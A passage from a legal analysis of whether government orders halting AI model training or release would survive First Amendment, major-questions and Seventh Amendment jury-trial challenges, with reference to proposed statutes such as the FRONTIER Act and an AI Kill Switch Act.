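*Freedman* may not apply, though. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system does not need these safeguards if it is unrelated to the content of speech. Courts have also distinguished what software expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code could be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function.

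The government would have a good argument that halting a model because it can break into networks is also about function, particularly while the model has no audience. The developer would have a better argument if officials feared that people would learn from the model how to make a weapon, since the danger would then come from the content of its answers. That argument would be stronger still if the order blocked release. A five-day order that only a judge could extend would nearly satisfy *Freedman* in any of these cases, provided the judge then reached a final decision quickly.

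### Clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning against the CDC's eviction ban in 2021 and applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). An agency that tried to halt commercial training under a law written for exports or government purchasing could be challenged on this ground. Officials might answer that they were protecting national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine in that field.

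A statute that expressly covers a model's development, as section 8 does, largely removes the problem for an order against one developer. The problem might return if the Commerce Secretary issued matching orders to every developer and kept renewing them. Because section 8 describes a danger from a particular model, the companies could argue that Congress had not clearly approved a lasting halt to the whole industry.

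### Juries and daily fines

*SEC v. Jarkesy*, the 2024 ruling against SEC fines without a jury trial, matters more to fines for disobeying a halt order than to the order itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court gave most weight to the remedy, because fines punish people and courts of law traditionally imposed them. The Court found confirmation in the resemblance between securities fraud and the older legal claim of fraud.

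The AI Kill Switch Act's fines would be open to challenge under this ruling, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would impose them after an administrative hearing. The government could reply that disobeying an AI shutdown order resembles no traditional legal claim, and that the Court has let agencies decide some cases of that kind without a jury. But in *Jarkesy* the Court told courts to apply that exception with care, so Congress would be taking a considerable risk.

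The FRONTIER Act is safer because the Attorney General would have to sue to collect a fine. A jury might then decide whether the developer had disobeyed the order, but section 8 would bar the jury from considering whether a final order was valid. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in Notice & Comment, notes that the Court in *FCC v. AT&T* relied partly on the companies' explicit right to a jury before they had to pay. A developer could argue that a jury trial means little if the jury can't question the Secretary's finding of danger.

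The government could compare the order to an injunction, which people must generally obey until a court lifts it, even if they think it is wrong. But a judge issues an injunction, while the Secretary would make the finding here. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by letting the developer contest the finding of danger in the case about the fine, while the halt stayed in force.
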